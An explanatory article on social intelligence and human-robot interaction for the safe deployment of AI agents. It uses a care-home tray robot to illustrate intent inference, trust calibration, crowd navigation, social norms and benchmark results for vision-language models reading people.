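# Social intelligence and human-robot interaction in the safe deployment of AI agents

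## What is social intelligence in a machine, and why might safety depend on it?

Social intelligence is the ability to perceive people's cues, infer their goals and beliefs, act within social norms and make one's own behaviour understood. Social scientists began using the term to describe people early in the twentieth century, and roboticists have tried since the 1990s to give machines some of this ability. Their work belongs to human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of how people and robots perceive, communicate with and affect each other. Social intelligence matters for safety because robots have begun to move from fenced-off factory cells to hospitals, shops, pavements and private homes, where they meet people who have not been trained to deal with them.

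### Robots, agents and the people near them

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) traces the word to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* and a Czech term for forced labour. An AI agent is a system that chooses its own steps towards a goal. Some agents control robots, while others exist only as software and act by sending messages or filling in forms.

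A social robot deals with people through speech, gaze, gesture or similar means. *A survey of socially interactive robots* (Fong, Nourbakhsh and Dautenhahn, 2003) defines the category loosely, as robots for which social interaction with people is important. A floor-scrubbing machine in a supermarket hardly qualifies, but it has to get around shoppers all day, so the safety question applies to it as much as to a talking companion robot. Most of those shoppers are bystanders, meaning people near a robot who don't own or operate it and haven't agreed to deal with it.

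Two kinds of AI model are now common in robotics. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and produces text. For example, it might describe a camera frame as "the man by the door looks unsteady". A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction, such as "take this tray to room 12", into movements of wheels or arms.

A norm is a rule of conduct that people in a given setting expect one another to keep, usually without writing it down. *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and Morency, 2024) gives silence in a library and yelling at a hockey match as examples, which also show that behavior expected in one setting can be inappropriate in another.

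Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and knowledge to others and to predict their behaviour from them. *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind* (Williams, Fiore and Jentsch, 2022) describes the best-known test of it. A child hears that Sally put a marble in one place and that Anne moved it while Sally was away, and then has to say where Sally will look. The right answer is the original place, because Sally falsely believes the marble is still there. Psychologists have traditionally held that children can do this from about age four. In a harder version, Grace watches the whole thing, and the child has to say what Grace knows about what Sally thinks. Two people who meet in a doorway may need the same nested reasoning (he thinks that she thinks he is going left), and they usually get through without noticing it.

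### Where the idea came from

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike distinguished social intelligence from skill with ideas and skill with objects. He described it as the ability to understand and manage other people and "to act wisely in human relations" (quoted in Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Human-Centered Artificial Social Intelligence (HC-ASI)*). A century later psychologists still disagree about how to define it and have trouble measuring it. Williams and colleagues report that tests have problems with validity and reliability, especially tests of non-verbal social intelligence, and that self-ratings risk bias. The component abilities they collect from earlier research include perspective-taking and knowledge of social rules, but also the use of social techniques to manipulate others, so social intelligence does not guarantee good will.

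Research on social intelligence extended to robots in the 1990s. The review by Mathur and colleagues mentions work from that decade on controlling groups of robots and, by 1999, on robots that attended to faces and communicated intent. Breazeal (2005), in *Designing Socially Intelligent Robots*, argued that ordinary consumers would want personal robots they could talk to, work with and teach. Dautenhahn (2007), in *Socially intelligent robots*, went further, calling social and interactive skills "necessary requirements" in many applications where robots must interact with people or other robots.

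Dautenhahn used two research programmes as illustrations. One was developing a "robotiquette" for a robot companion, a set of social rules that would make its behaviour comfortable and acceptable to humans. The other concerned robots as educational or therapeutic toys for children with autism. Comfort and acceptance determine whether people will tolerate a robot, which is a separate matter from whether it hurts them. A vacuum cleaner, for example, can lack social skills and still be harmless. The claim that *safety* depends on social skill therefore goes further than the original claim that social skill is necessary, and it needs its own support.

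Meanwhile, the scope widened beyond robots. Williams and colleagues wrote of "artificial social intelligence" in any agent that works in a team with humans. Their main example is an agent that accompanies soldiers abroad and helps to calm an encounter with a local civilian by tracking what each side believes and wants. This agent would not strictly need a body. Mathur and colleagues use "Social-AI" for any agent that can sense, reason about, learn from and respond to the feelings, behaviour and thinking of others, including text chatbots, animated characters and physical robots. They found 3,257 relevant papers from 1979 to 2023 across six branches of computing, with interest accelerating in the last decade. By their account, most of the progress came from static datasets, synthetic data and controlled laboratory interactions, and concerned moments or short exchanges. Researchers have paid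 much less attention to interactions over days or years, even though people live with machines for that long.

### A corridor in a care home

Suppose a care home uses a wheeled robot, about waist high, to take lunch trays to residents' rooms. In a corridor 1.5 metres wide, it meets a resident coming the other way with a walking frame. The robot is 60 centimetres wide and the frame is 65, which leaves a total of 25 centimetres for the gap between them and the gap on either side. The resident is a bystander, because the managers bought the robot without anyone asking her.

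Mathur and colleagues list six competencies in social intelligence, and the robot would need all of them to pass her gracefully. It would have to notice that she is gripping the frame hard (social perception). It would need to know the local norm that whoever has the frame goes first (social knowledge) and remember that this resident is deaf in one ear (social memory). It could infer from the time of day and her direction that she is going to the dining room (social reasoning). It would have to work out what she would do if it backed up (social creativity, which they link to theory of mind). And it would have to keep adjusting as she adjusts (social interaction).

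Social failures between a person and a robot can lead to harm in three ways. The robot can misread the person, meaning that its software wrongly estimates what she is doing or is about to do. The person can misread the robot. The person can also start to ignore the robot, or defer to it too much, so that a safety task they share is left undone.

When a resident stops near a robot, she may be giving way, out of breath, or about to turn into her room, and the robot's next movement depends on which of these its software infers. If it infers that she is giving way when she is only getting her balance back, the robot drives into the space she is about to use. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) lists inaccurate prediction of human motion among the ways a robot's active safety systems fail. It adds that how severe a contact is depends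 partly on where it lands on the body and on the person's capacity to recoil. A nudge that would barely affect a nurse could knock an eighty-five-year-old's walking frame out from under her. Even without contact, a close, rapid approach can startle someone with poor balance and make her fall.

A resident can misread a robot even when the robot's estimate of her is perfect. Suppose the robot stops. Pagliarani and colleagues observe that a robot's hesitation may reflect caution, yielding, replanning or outright failure. These look alike from the outside. The resident takes the pause for courtesy, as she would with a human porter, and steps forward, but the robot has finished computing a new path and moves too. People tend to explain machines as they explain each other, by what they see and want (philosophers call this the intentional stance), which works only while the guesses are right. According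 to the same paper, ambiguous modes and poorly communicated hazards can draw people too close to the robot, or into its workspace at the wrong time.

Heeding is different because the harm need not involve the robot's movement. Suppose the floor around the corner is wet, and the robot plays a message asking the resident to wait for a carer. She and the robot now share the task of keeping her off the wet patch. If it has given her false warnings all week, she may walk on. But after months of good warnings, she may take its silence to mean the floor is safe, even on a day when its sensors cannot detect water on pale linoleum. The staff can make the same mistake and stop checking the floor because they assume the robot does it. One route to harm can also lead to another, since a resident who has had two clumsy encounters with the robot has some reason to ignore its next warning.

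A robot with a low error rate can still make many mistakes. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot which acts as intended 99% of the time, and makes 10,000 movements a day, makes 100 mistakes a day. At the same rate, a care home with 200 corridor encounters a day between robots and people would have two that went wrong, though most of those would cause nothing worse than brief awkwardness. The records of robots already working among the public could show how often such encounters cause injury.

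Even a well-documented route to harm would not show that the robot needs social intelligence, because simpler measures might prevent the harm. The home could send the trays round while the residents are already at table, pad the robot and slow it to the pace of the frame, or paint a robot lane on the floor. The stronger claim to test is that some of these harms would persist despite such measures, or that the measures would make the robot too useless to keep, and that a machine with some grasp of people would avoid the harms. The loss of usefulness is a serious concern because, according to Pagliarani and colleagues, a robot that can protect people only by avoiding them may halt or withdraw so often that working alongside it becomes impossible. In a corridor 1.5 metres wide, a robot that stops whenever anyone comes near is an obstacle that the resident has to steer round.

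### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is what a person feels towards a robot, and it shifts with their experience, the setting and how reliable the robot seems. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, though everyday speech conflates the two. Pagliarani and colleagues define it as the extent to which a robot's body, behaviour and signals support appropriate reliance, by bystanders as well as direct users. A person's trust can easily fail to match the robot's trustworthiness. The resident may lean on a soft, friendly-looking robot that would roll away under her weight, or refuse to share the corridor with one that has never even brushed against anyone.

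In this framework, a trustworthy robot has to keep physical risk within limits suited to the setting, and people must be able to anticipate its actions, infer its goals and form an accurate idea of what it can do. The framework calls for separate evidence on each point because success on one is weak evidence of success on the others. A perfectly predictable robot can still hit hard, for example. The framework is proposed as a research agenda and still has to be validated, but the distinction it draws is already useful for interpreting surveys. If residents report feeling at ease with a robot, the survey measures their trust but cannot establish that the trust is justified.

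Williams and colleagues start from the human side and discuss promoting trust, mainly through agents whose workings are clear to their teammates. They warn that people who distrust a capable agent won't delegate tasks to it, and that people who rely on it too heavily become complacent and miss its errors. Making an agent's workings clear suits teammates, who have time to learn how it behaves, but a visitor who meets the tray robot once can judge it only by its appearance and its next two seconds of movement. For teammates and visitors alike, raising trust makes people safer only when the robot deserves more trust than it already gets.

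### How far deployment has gone

Most robots in use are single-purpose machines. According to Rachman and colleagues, about 5 million work in industry, typically repeating one job such as spray-painting cars or assembling circuit boards. Household robots are far more numerous and just as specialised. Pagliarani and colleagues report that more than 50 million Roomba vacuum cleaners have operated in private homes.

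The machines most like the one in the corridor are called professional service robots. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), reports sales of almost 250,000 of them in 2025, compared with 34.2 million consumer robots. Transport and logistics accounted for 117,500 of the professional robots, followed by hospitality and then cleaning. The IFR counted sales from a sample of 238 suppliers and did not scale the figures up to the whole industry, so the true totals are probably higher.

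Humanoids, robots with roughly the shape of a person, are few but multiplying fast. Rachman and colleagues give about 2,500 shipped in 2024 and a projection of about 82,000 for 2026, for which they link to the market-research firm Yano Research. Other forecasts for 2026 vary widely:

- more than 50,000, from Counterpoint Research, which counted just over 22,000 in the first half of the year, as The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports;
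- around 60,000, from Smart Analytics Global, which counted about 19,100 in the same six months, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026);
- around 90,000, from Bank of America, in TechCentral.ie's *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (2026).

The half-year counts make 82,000 look high. To reach it, manufacturers would have to ship some 60,000 humanoids between July and December, close to three times as many as they shipped from January to June. Even 50,000 would be twenty times the 2024 figure.

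Few of these machines yet work among the public. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) puts 2025 production at more than 20,000, with around 10% in real-world use and the rest mainly in research, data collection and entertainment. IFR counts about 7,000 sales for the same year because it includes only models taller than 140 centimetres that buyers intend for commercial or professional work. It adds that most current applications are specialised and often need teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot from a distance. In those cases a person still makes much of the social judgement, though through a camera and a remote control. For the next few years, care-home residents are much more likely to meet a cart carrying trays than a humanoid robot.

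## How does a robot work out what people want and what they will do next?

Robots commonly infer a person's goal by working backwards from their behaviour, a method roboticists call inverse planning. The most likely goal is the one that would make the behaviour sensible, and the robot can use it to predict the person's next few steps. People make the same kind of inference when they see a man hurrying towards a bus stop with his arm out and conclude that he wants to catch the bus.

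### From a path to a goal

Suppose the care home's dining room has a garden door on one side and a serving counter on the other. A resident gets up and starts walking, and the tray robot has to get past without crossing her path. Its software lists the places she might be going and assumes that people mostly take efficient routes. It then updates the probability of each place with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

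P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−extra cost / λ)

The symbols mean the following:

- P(goal | behaviour) is the probability that she has a certain goal, given what the robot has seen her do.
- P(goal) is the prior, the probability of that goal before she moved.
- The extra cost is the length of the detour she has made if that is her goal. It equals the distance she has walked, plus the shortest way from here to the goal, minus the shortest way from where she started.
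- λ (lambda) is the noise parameter, which says how loosely behaviour and goals are linked. Here it is in metres, like the cost.
- exp is the exponential function. Each λ metres of detour divide a goal's weight by about 2.7.
- ∝ means "proportional to". The software works out the right-hand side for every goal and scales the results so that they add up to 100%.

Say her path so far suits the door exactly and would be a 1-metre detour for the counter. With equal priors and λ = 0.5, the door has a weight of 1 and the counter has exp(−2), or about 0.135, so the robot gives the door 88%. With λ = 5, which suits someone wandering about, the counter's weight is 0.82 and the door gets only 55%. The same calculation for other detours gives these probabilities for the door:

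| λ | Counter would be a 0.5 m detour | 1 m detour | 3 m detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 88% | over 99% |
| 5 | 52% | 55% | 65% |

Priors can outweigh the evidence from a metre of walking. If it is nearly lunchtime and nine in ten residents who get up are going to the counter, the same path with λ = 0.5 gives a 45% probability that the resident is going to the door.

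The survey *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (2019) credits Ziebart and colleagues with an influential version of this method from 2009, which models pedestrians as nearly optimal decision makers with some randomness. Another model in the survey, from 2010, scores paths by combining their length, distance from obstacles and smoothness of steering, rather than by length alone. Software can learn how much each factor matters through inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the weights that would make people's recorded behaviour close to the best available.

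The goals don't have to be places either. In a corridor, it may be enough to predict whether she will pass on the left or the right. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) applies the same formula to a pedestrian trying to work out what a robot will do, with λ standing for how distracted the pedestrian is.

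### Confidently wrong

Suppose the designers set λ to 0.1 because most people in their recordings walked straight to their goals. After a single metre that favours the door, the robot calculates odds of about 22,000 to 1 that the resident is going there. But she is going to the counter, and she likes to look at the bird feeder on the way. The robot drives through the space it expects her to leave empty, and she turns into its path.

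A missing goal can cause the same problem even when λ is reasonable. The formula only compares the goals on the list, so it can't show that her path suits none of them. If she is going to an armchair that isn't on the list, her route might be a 1-metre detour on the way to the door and a 3-metre detour on the way to the counter. With λ = 0.5, the robot would give the door a probability of 98%, even though she is walking to the armchair.

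In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) deal with this by having the robot keep estimating λ while it watches the person. (They use β, which is 1/λ.) Their robot considers about ten possible values and, after each step the person takes, raises the probability of the values that made that step likely.

A simplified case shows how fast this works. Suppose the robot is sure of her goal and considers only λ = 0.5 and λ = 5, equally likely. At each step she can go straight on or take a step that adds a metre to her route. Someone with λ = 0.5 would take the longer step 12% of the time, and someone with λ = 5 would take it 45% of the time. If she takes it once, the probability of λ = 5 rises from 50% to 79%, and if she takes it again, to 93%. If she had gone straight on once instead, the probability of λ = 0.5 would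 have risen only from 50% to 62%. The robot therefore loses confidence faster than it gains it, which is safer than the reverse. It gradually gives older observations less weight, so one unusual movement doesn't make it too cautious for the rest of the day.

For each value of λ, the software calculates her probable positions one step from now, then two, and so on. When λ is probably high, the predicted positions are more spread out and the robot leaves more room. The robot rejects any path on which the estimated chance of a collision at any moment exceeds a limit, which Fisac and colleagues set at 1%.

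They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in a simulation in which a small drone had to cross the same space. One drone adjusted its confidence, while two others kept it fixed at values of λ = 0.1 and λ = 20. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people stepped around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the adjusting drone kept further away from them than either of the others and arrived sooner. When people walked to a place missing from the drone's list, all three kept similar distances, but the adjusting drone was several seconds faster.

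The spill result is the most interesting because the drone whose confidence stayed low came closer to people than the drone that adjusted its confidence. Permanent caution was both slower and less safe. The test was easy in another respect, though, because it used recordings of one person at a time, and a recorded person can't react to the drone by flinching or stepping aside.

Designers still have to choose how much doubt to allow for. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) describes a later system of the same kind, in which designers set the lowest confidence level according to how wide a range of human behaviour they want the robot to guard against. At very low confidence, the robot treats everything a person could physically do as equally likely.

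### People are not noisy optimisers

An obvious objection is that people don't plan an efficient route and then add random errors. A resident with dementia may set off every afternoon for a bedroom she gave up two years ago, which makes her path predictable. Other people stop suddenly in doorways, follow whoever is in front, or forget halfway why they got up. Under the formula, all of this counts as noise, and worse mistakes are less likely, which is often false of people.

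One reply is to include more factors in what the model assumes people try to minimise. A resident who goes the long way round by the handrail seems irrational if the model counts only distance, but the choice makes sense once it also counts the risk of falling. Another reply is to model irrational behaviour separately, as *Generic Prediction Architecture Considering both Rational and Irrational Driving Behaviors* (2019) sets out to do for cars.

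Fisac and colleagues stop treating λ as a fact about the person, which I think mostly answers the objection.

They treat it as a measure of how well the robot's model is currently working. If the resident with dementia walks away from every listed goal, the robot only has to detect that its predictions are failing and give her more room. It doesn't have to decide whether she is irrational or acting on information it lacks.

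That is good enough for keeping out of her way. It is much less useful to a robot that is supposed to help her, because a high λ means only that the robot doesn't know what she wants.

### From movements to wishes

A robot can use the same reasoning to work out what people value, as well as where they are going. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes what is now usually called an assistance game, played by a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The robot starts with a range of possibilities and narrows them down by observing what the person does.

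A person in an assistance game gains by showing clearly what she wants, because a robot that understands her is more useful to her, whereas a pedestrian crossing a room isn't trying to tell the robot anything. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) uses this incentive to let the robot interpret her actions partly as teaching. If she holds her cup out towards the robot when she could have put it down, the gesture is probably meant for the robot.

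What the robot can learn from her action therefore depends on what she would have done if she had wanted something else. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot's update depends on the person's whole way of choosing actions, as well as on the action it has just seen. If she says "thank you" whenever the robot comes in, it can't learn from those words whether she wanted the tea.

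Corrections are especially informative. Suppose the robot puts her tray on the left of the table and she pushes it over to the right. Someone who didn't mind where the tray went would seldom make that effort, so the robot should raise the probability that she wants it on the right. If she knows what she wants and the robot doesn't, her saying "stop" is also evidence that she would rather the robot do nothing than carry on. But a robot that began with 100% certainty about her wishes could learn nothing from either correction, because Bayes' rule never changes a probability of 100%.

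A care home robot also serves more than one person. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study robots that act for several people with different wishes, and warn that people may have a reason to mislead the robot. A resident who mildly prefers the radio could act as if he couldn't bear the television. In the version they analyse most closely, people first show their preferences by choosing among options, and the robot then tries to maximise everyone's total benefit. Anyone who fakes a preference has to live with the faked choice during that first stage, and the paper explores how far this discourages people from misleading the robot.

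### When should the robot ask?

Rachman and colleagues open their essay with a request to an imagined care robot: "Run me a bath—nice and toasty." The robot has to turn "toasty" into a temperature. Suppose the speaker means either warm or hot, and that asking her one short question does 1 unit of harm by annoying her. A bath that is too cool does 3 units because she has to wait for more hot water, and one that is too hot does 200 because it could scald her.

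If the robot is 80% sure that she means hot, a hot bath has an expected loss of 40 (a 20% chance of losing 200) and a warm bath has an expected loss of 2.4. Asking has a loss of 1, so the robot should ask. If it is 80% sure that she means warm, a warm bath has an expected loss of 0.6, so it should run the bath without asking. The robot is equally unsure in both cases, but only in the second does it have a guess with a smaller expected loss than asking.

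A robot can sometimes avoid asking what someone wants by remembering what they have said before. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a test of household robots, gives the example of a resident who says "It's raining" while tying their shoes. If the resident has said before that they cycle to work and want their rain jacket when it rains, the robot should fetch the jacket. If they have said that they drive and don't need rain gear, the robot may not need to fetch anything. Similarly, a robot could work out most of what "toasty" means if it remembered a complaint last Tuesday that the bath was too hot.

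Pagliarani and colleagues recommend that a robot yield or ask when its movements can't clear up an ambiguity, and they note that gathering information lets it put off actions it can't undo. A robot preparing a bath has plenty of time to gather information, because nothing irreversible happens until the resident gets in. It could run the water warm and have her test it with her hand.

Jackson and Williams (2022) warn that a robot can seem willing to carry out a command if it asks for clarification before considering whether the command is acceptable. If a visitor says "take her pills away" and the robot replies "which pills?", the visitor may conclude that it has agreed. Even a clear answer doesn't make an action safe. If the resident says she wants the bath as hot as it goes, the robot knows exactly what she wants but still shouldn't fill the bath with scalding water.

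### Why robots freeze in crowds

When a robot is unsure where one person will go, it takes a wider path around them, but with twenty people nearby it may find no path at all. Suppose it accepts a collision risk of up to 1%. It can take a path with a 0.5% chance of colliding with one person. If ten people moving independently each pose that risk, the total is nearly 5%, and the robot has to reject the path. The uncertainty grows as the robot looks further ahead, because someone who walks at 1 metre per second could be anywhere within 3 metres of their current position after three seconds. The predicted positions soon cover the whole floor, so the robot stops or shuffles back and forth, even though people are walking through the same crowd without trouble. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

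*Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) traces how robots' treatment of the people around them has changed. RHINO and MINERVA, which guided visitors round museums in Bonn and Washington in 1997 and 1998, treated people as obstacles that wouldn't react. They served thousands of requests that way, but such robots tend to block people's paths. They can also get into a "reciprocal dance", in which robot and person surprise each other and dodge from side to side. Later researchers added uncertainty about where each person would go, but then their robots began to freeze.

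*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports an argument that robots would still freeze in crowds even if they could predict each individual perfectly. Suppose two visitors are walking side by side towards the tray robot in a corridor. A forecast that assumes they ignore the robot shows them filling the corridor all the way along, so the robot backs up or stops. In fact, one visitor would drop behind the other as the robot approached, but the robot can't plan for that gap unless it expects people to react to its approach.

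The remedy is to predict people's movements and plan the robot's own together. For each move it could make, the robot predicts how the people nearby would adapt, then chooses the move with the best outcome for the robot and the people combined. Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Some systems use game theory to look for a set of routes in which nobody could do better by changing only their own route. Others reduce the problem to who passes whom on which side, so there are far fewer possibilities to consider.

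Such a model can learn its costs from recordings of crowds. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (2024) learned them for pedestrians reacting to each other at a busy campus junction. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a model that treated each pedestrian separately and those of a model that imitated recorded paths. This is some evidence that assuming people behave roughly efficiently is useful, even though the assumption isn't strictly true. The method needed a mathematical shortcut that made it slightly less accurate, and exactly how much less is still an open problem.

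Expecting people to cooperate is also risky, because they may not. Most visitors can step aside for a robot, but a resident with a walking frame may be unable to, and a resident who hasn't seen the robot won't try. Fisac and colleagues assumed that the person would do nothing to avoid their drone, and made the drone wholly responsible for keeping clear. A sensible compromise would be for the tray robot to count on someone making room only while it can still stop if they don't.

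*Frozone* (2020) offers another way to keep a robot from freezing in crowds of up to one person per square metre, without relying on people to cooperate. It predicts where pedestrians are about to box the robot in and steers round that area early. According to the paper, freezing in denser crowds is hard to avoid completely without human cooperation, which the robot can ask for. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes earlier systems in which a robot asks two people who are talking whether it may pass between them, or waits out of the way at a narrow passage until the other person has gone through.

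### Personal space, passing sides, groups and queues

A robot can avoid collisions and still be rude. Mavrogiannis and colleagues model this by giving each robot two costs to minimise, one for its own journey, such as time and distance, and one for social considerations, such as coming too close to someone. A weight sets how much the social cost counts.

Personal space is the norm that roboticists have built in most directly, usually as a penalty that rises as the robot gets nearer to a person. More distance isn't always better. Goyal and colleagues describe hallway experiments by Pacchierotti and colleagues in which passing too close invaded people's personal space, while a very wide detour looked inefficient. In the corridor, the tray robot and the resident's walking frame have 25 centimetres to spare between them, so a rule that the robot must stay a metre away from people would make it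 freeze whenever it met her. A penalty, unlike a fixed rule, lets the robot pass close to her when there is no other way through, and the robot can make up for the closeness by slowing down.

Choosing which side to pass on is simpler, because either side works as long as both parties follow the same convention. The robots in those hallway experiments moved early to the side that local people expected. A robot that keeps right will repeatedly meet people head-on in a place where they keep left.

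Software that tracks people one at a time handles groups poorly. It treats two friends chatting a metre and a half apart as separate obstacles with free space between them. Some systems therefore cluster pedestrians who stand or move together and plan a path round the cluster. In a queue, the robot also has to work out which end is the back and whether it should join, and it must not treat the gap that a customer politely leaves before the till as free space.

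These norms differ between countries, and sometimes between buildings. People stand closer to strangers in some places than in others. In Cuba, someone who joins a queue often asks who is last and then sits wherever there is shade, so a robot that looks for a line won't find one. In Nautilus' *How to Build a Trustworthy Robot* (2026), Sharmita Dey, a roboticist at ETH Zurich, lists learning norms across cultures and contexts among the biggest design challenges, and adds that data on physical interaction are tedious to collect. Some norms are so local that it may be easier to tell the robot about them. Kim and colleagues do this in one part of their test, which checks whether the robot follows norms it has been given as a family celebrates Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year.

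### Learning manners from images

Writing a separate penalty for every social norm is slow, so some researchers hope that models trained on huge numbers of images and texts have already learned the norms. A vision-language model (VLM) can take a camera frame and output an action, such as "turn right", and a vision-language-action model (VLA) can output the path itself.

In *Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models*, Xiao and Yamasaki (2026) showed vision language models pictures taken from a robot's viewpoint and compared the models' choices with actions that annotators had labelled as correct. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, matched the label in 50% to 63% of cases on one dataset and 50% to 56% on another, depending on how the instructions were worded. The first dataset had only 60 test pictures, so the difference between the best and worst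 wording was eight pictures. A mismatch isn't always a mistake, because slowing down may be as polite as turning right. GPT-4o is also far behind current models.

Xiao and Yamasaki made a more lasting finding when they trained smaller models on examples of social navigation. The training improved the models' scene descriptions, predictions and reasoning much more than their choice of action. A model can correctly predict that a woman is about to cross in front of the robot and still choose the wrong move.

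In *Act on What You See*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap inside OmniVLA, a VLA that had learned to navigate by copying recorded drives. They digitally replaced the pedestrians in pavement scenes with objects in the same positions, and OmniVLA's planned paths showed no systematic difference. How far it swerved depended mostly on how strongly the obstacle stood out from the background. On that evidence, it would give less room to a person whose clothes blend into the background than to a brightly coloured object.

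Wang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity. These could tell people from objects and detect approaching danger with about 74% accuracy, but the model didn't use this information when it chose a path. So they retrained it in two stages. In the first, it learned from pairs of matched scenes to leave more room for a person than for an object. In the second, they searched the recordings for moments when the robot was about a second away from coming within 30 centimetres of something, and taught the model to slow down and steer away, or to stop if the gap would be under 15 centimetres.

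The model treated people and objects appropriately in 52.8% of matched scenes at the start, 96% after the first stage, and 93% at the end. Near-collisions, meaning frames with less than 60 centimetres of clearance, rose slightly after the first stage, from 2,460 to 2,580 of the 4,902 test frames, then fell to 334 by the end. Learning to tell people from objects did not reduce near-collisions until the model had also learned to act early on signs of danger.

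Even after both stages, the model gave people on average only 4.5 centimetres more room than it gave objects. Most of the improvement in safety therefore came from keeping further away from everything. This could easily have made the robot freeze, as apparently happened with NoMaD, a rival system in the same test that had just 511 near-collisions but completed only 0.4% of its route. The retrained model completed 96.7%. However, these figures come from recorded scenes, so pedestrians could not respond to the path the model chose. The recordings also came from outdoor pavements, where people have more room to step aside than a resident with a walking frame has in a corridor.

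## How well do current AI models read people and social situations?

Current AI models read people less well than humans do on nearly every test that compares the two. They can often predict what will happen next in a scene, but they are bad at reading faces and seldom act on a social norm unless someone mentions it. Most of the tests involve vision-language models, and new models come out every few months, so the scores apply only to the models tested.

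### How will this end?

In *Bad Idea or Good Prediction?* (2026), described by the news site Infobae, Parreira, Quan and colleagues at Cornell University showed six models short videos and asked whether each situation would end well or badly. One video showed a man driving a lawnmower at high speed. The best open model, which a robot maker can download and run on its own hardware, was right about 70% of the time. The best closed model was right about 63% of the time, close to the average person's score.

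The researchers also showed the models only the faces of people watching the scenes. Accuracy fell to between 44.5% and 53.8%, about the same as chance, and some models gave the same answer for every video. Models that the same group had trained earlier could predict the endings from the faces, so the faces contained useful information that the general-purpose models didn't pick up.

This matters in a care home because a robot often can't see the hazard itself. If the floor is wet round the corner, the robot's only evidence may be the face of a carer who has just watched a resident step onto it, and with one of these models it would probably miss the warning. But the models tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer ones have long since replaced, so the scores don't show what a robot could do now.

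In 2025, Leyla Isik, Kathy Garcia and their colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published a much larger comparison, *Modeling dynamic social vision highlights gaps between deep learning and humans*. They cut hundreds of videos down to three-second clips, each showing two people. Volunteers rated the clips from 1 to 5 on questions such as whether the two people were facing each other and whether the mood was positive. The researchers then had more than 350 models predict the ratings. According to Popular Science's *AI still can't beat humans at reading social cues*, the volunteers tended to agree with one another, while the models' answers varied widely.

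Language models generally did better than image and video models, but they had the advantage of reading captions written by people instead of watching the clips. A caption like "two friends argue over a map" already states the relationship and what is happening. A follow-up, *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025), tested 351 vision models and found that information about 3D body positions brought predictions closer to human judgements. Some of the failures may therefore occur simply because models misjudge where people are in space. Two people who overlap in a flat picture may be hugging, or one may be three metres behind the other. The original study used mostly open models, some of them several years old, and left out the latest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

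Average scores can also overstate a model's ability. In *VIBE* (2025), another test of whether vision-language models can interpret social situations, GPT-4o mini scored 75% and two people averaged 92.5%. On questions built from negated statements, though, GPT-4o mini was right 95% of the time when the correct answer was "false" and only 17% of the time when it was "true", compared with 95% and 82% for the two people. Most of the model's apparent skill on those questions came from its tendency to answer "false".

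### Who wants something from the robot?

Suppose the tray robot stands in the dining room while residents help themselves. It needs to predict whether someone walking up is about to take a plate, because an unsteady person could fall if the robot drives off as she reaches for one. Lorenzo-Louis, Luvison and Ivaldi (2026) tested nearly the same situation in *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning*.

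They used recordings from Shelfy, a stationary robot that holds out a tray, and picked 100 people who came near it. Twenty-five of them went on to take something from the tray or put something on it. Their clips stopped about a second before they did so. The other clips stopped when the person was closest to the robot, which made the task harder than spotting people who were walking away. The counts here follow from the rates in the paper:

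| Who or what judged | People flagged | Correctly | Wrongly | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five human annotators, from video (average) | 30 | 21 | 9 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from one cropped picture | 24 | 14 | 10 | 0.57 |
| ST-GCN, a small model that tracks body joints | 48 | 18 | 30 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, from video | 63 | 21 | 42 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.6-Flash, from video | 58 | 18 | 40 | 0.43 |
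| InternVL3-1B, from video | 100 | 25 | 75 | 0.40 |

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged people who used the tray, with recall, the share of tray users whom the judge flagged. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so F1 is high only when both rates are high. InternVL3-1B flagged everybody, so its recall was perfect, but its precision of 25% kept its F1 down to 0.40.

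When the models had video, they often treated anyone who was approaching as a customer. The annotators could also use where people were looking, whether their hands were full, and whether they were slowing down or just passing. A robot running Qwen3.8-Max would catch as many of the real customers as a person would, but it would also wait for 42 people who wanted nothing. Qwen3.8-Max did worse than Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, even though it has nearly seventy times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

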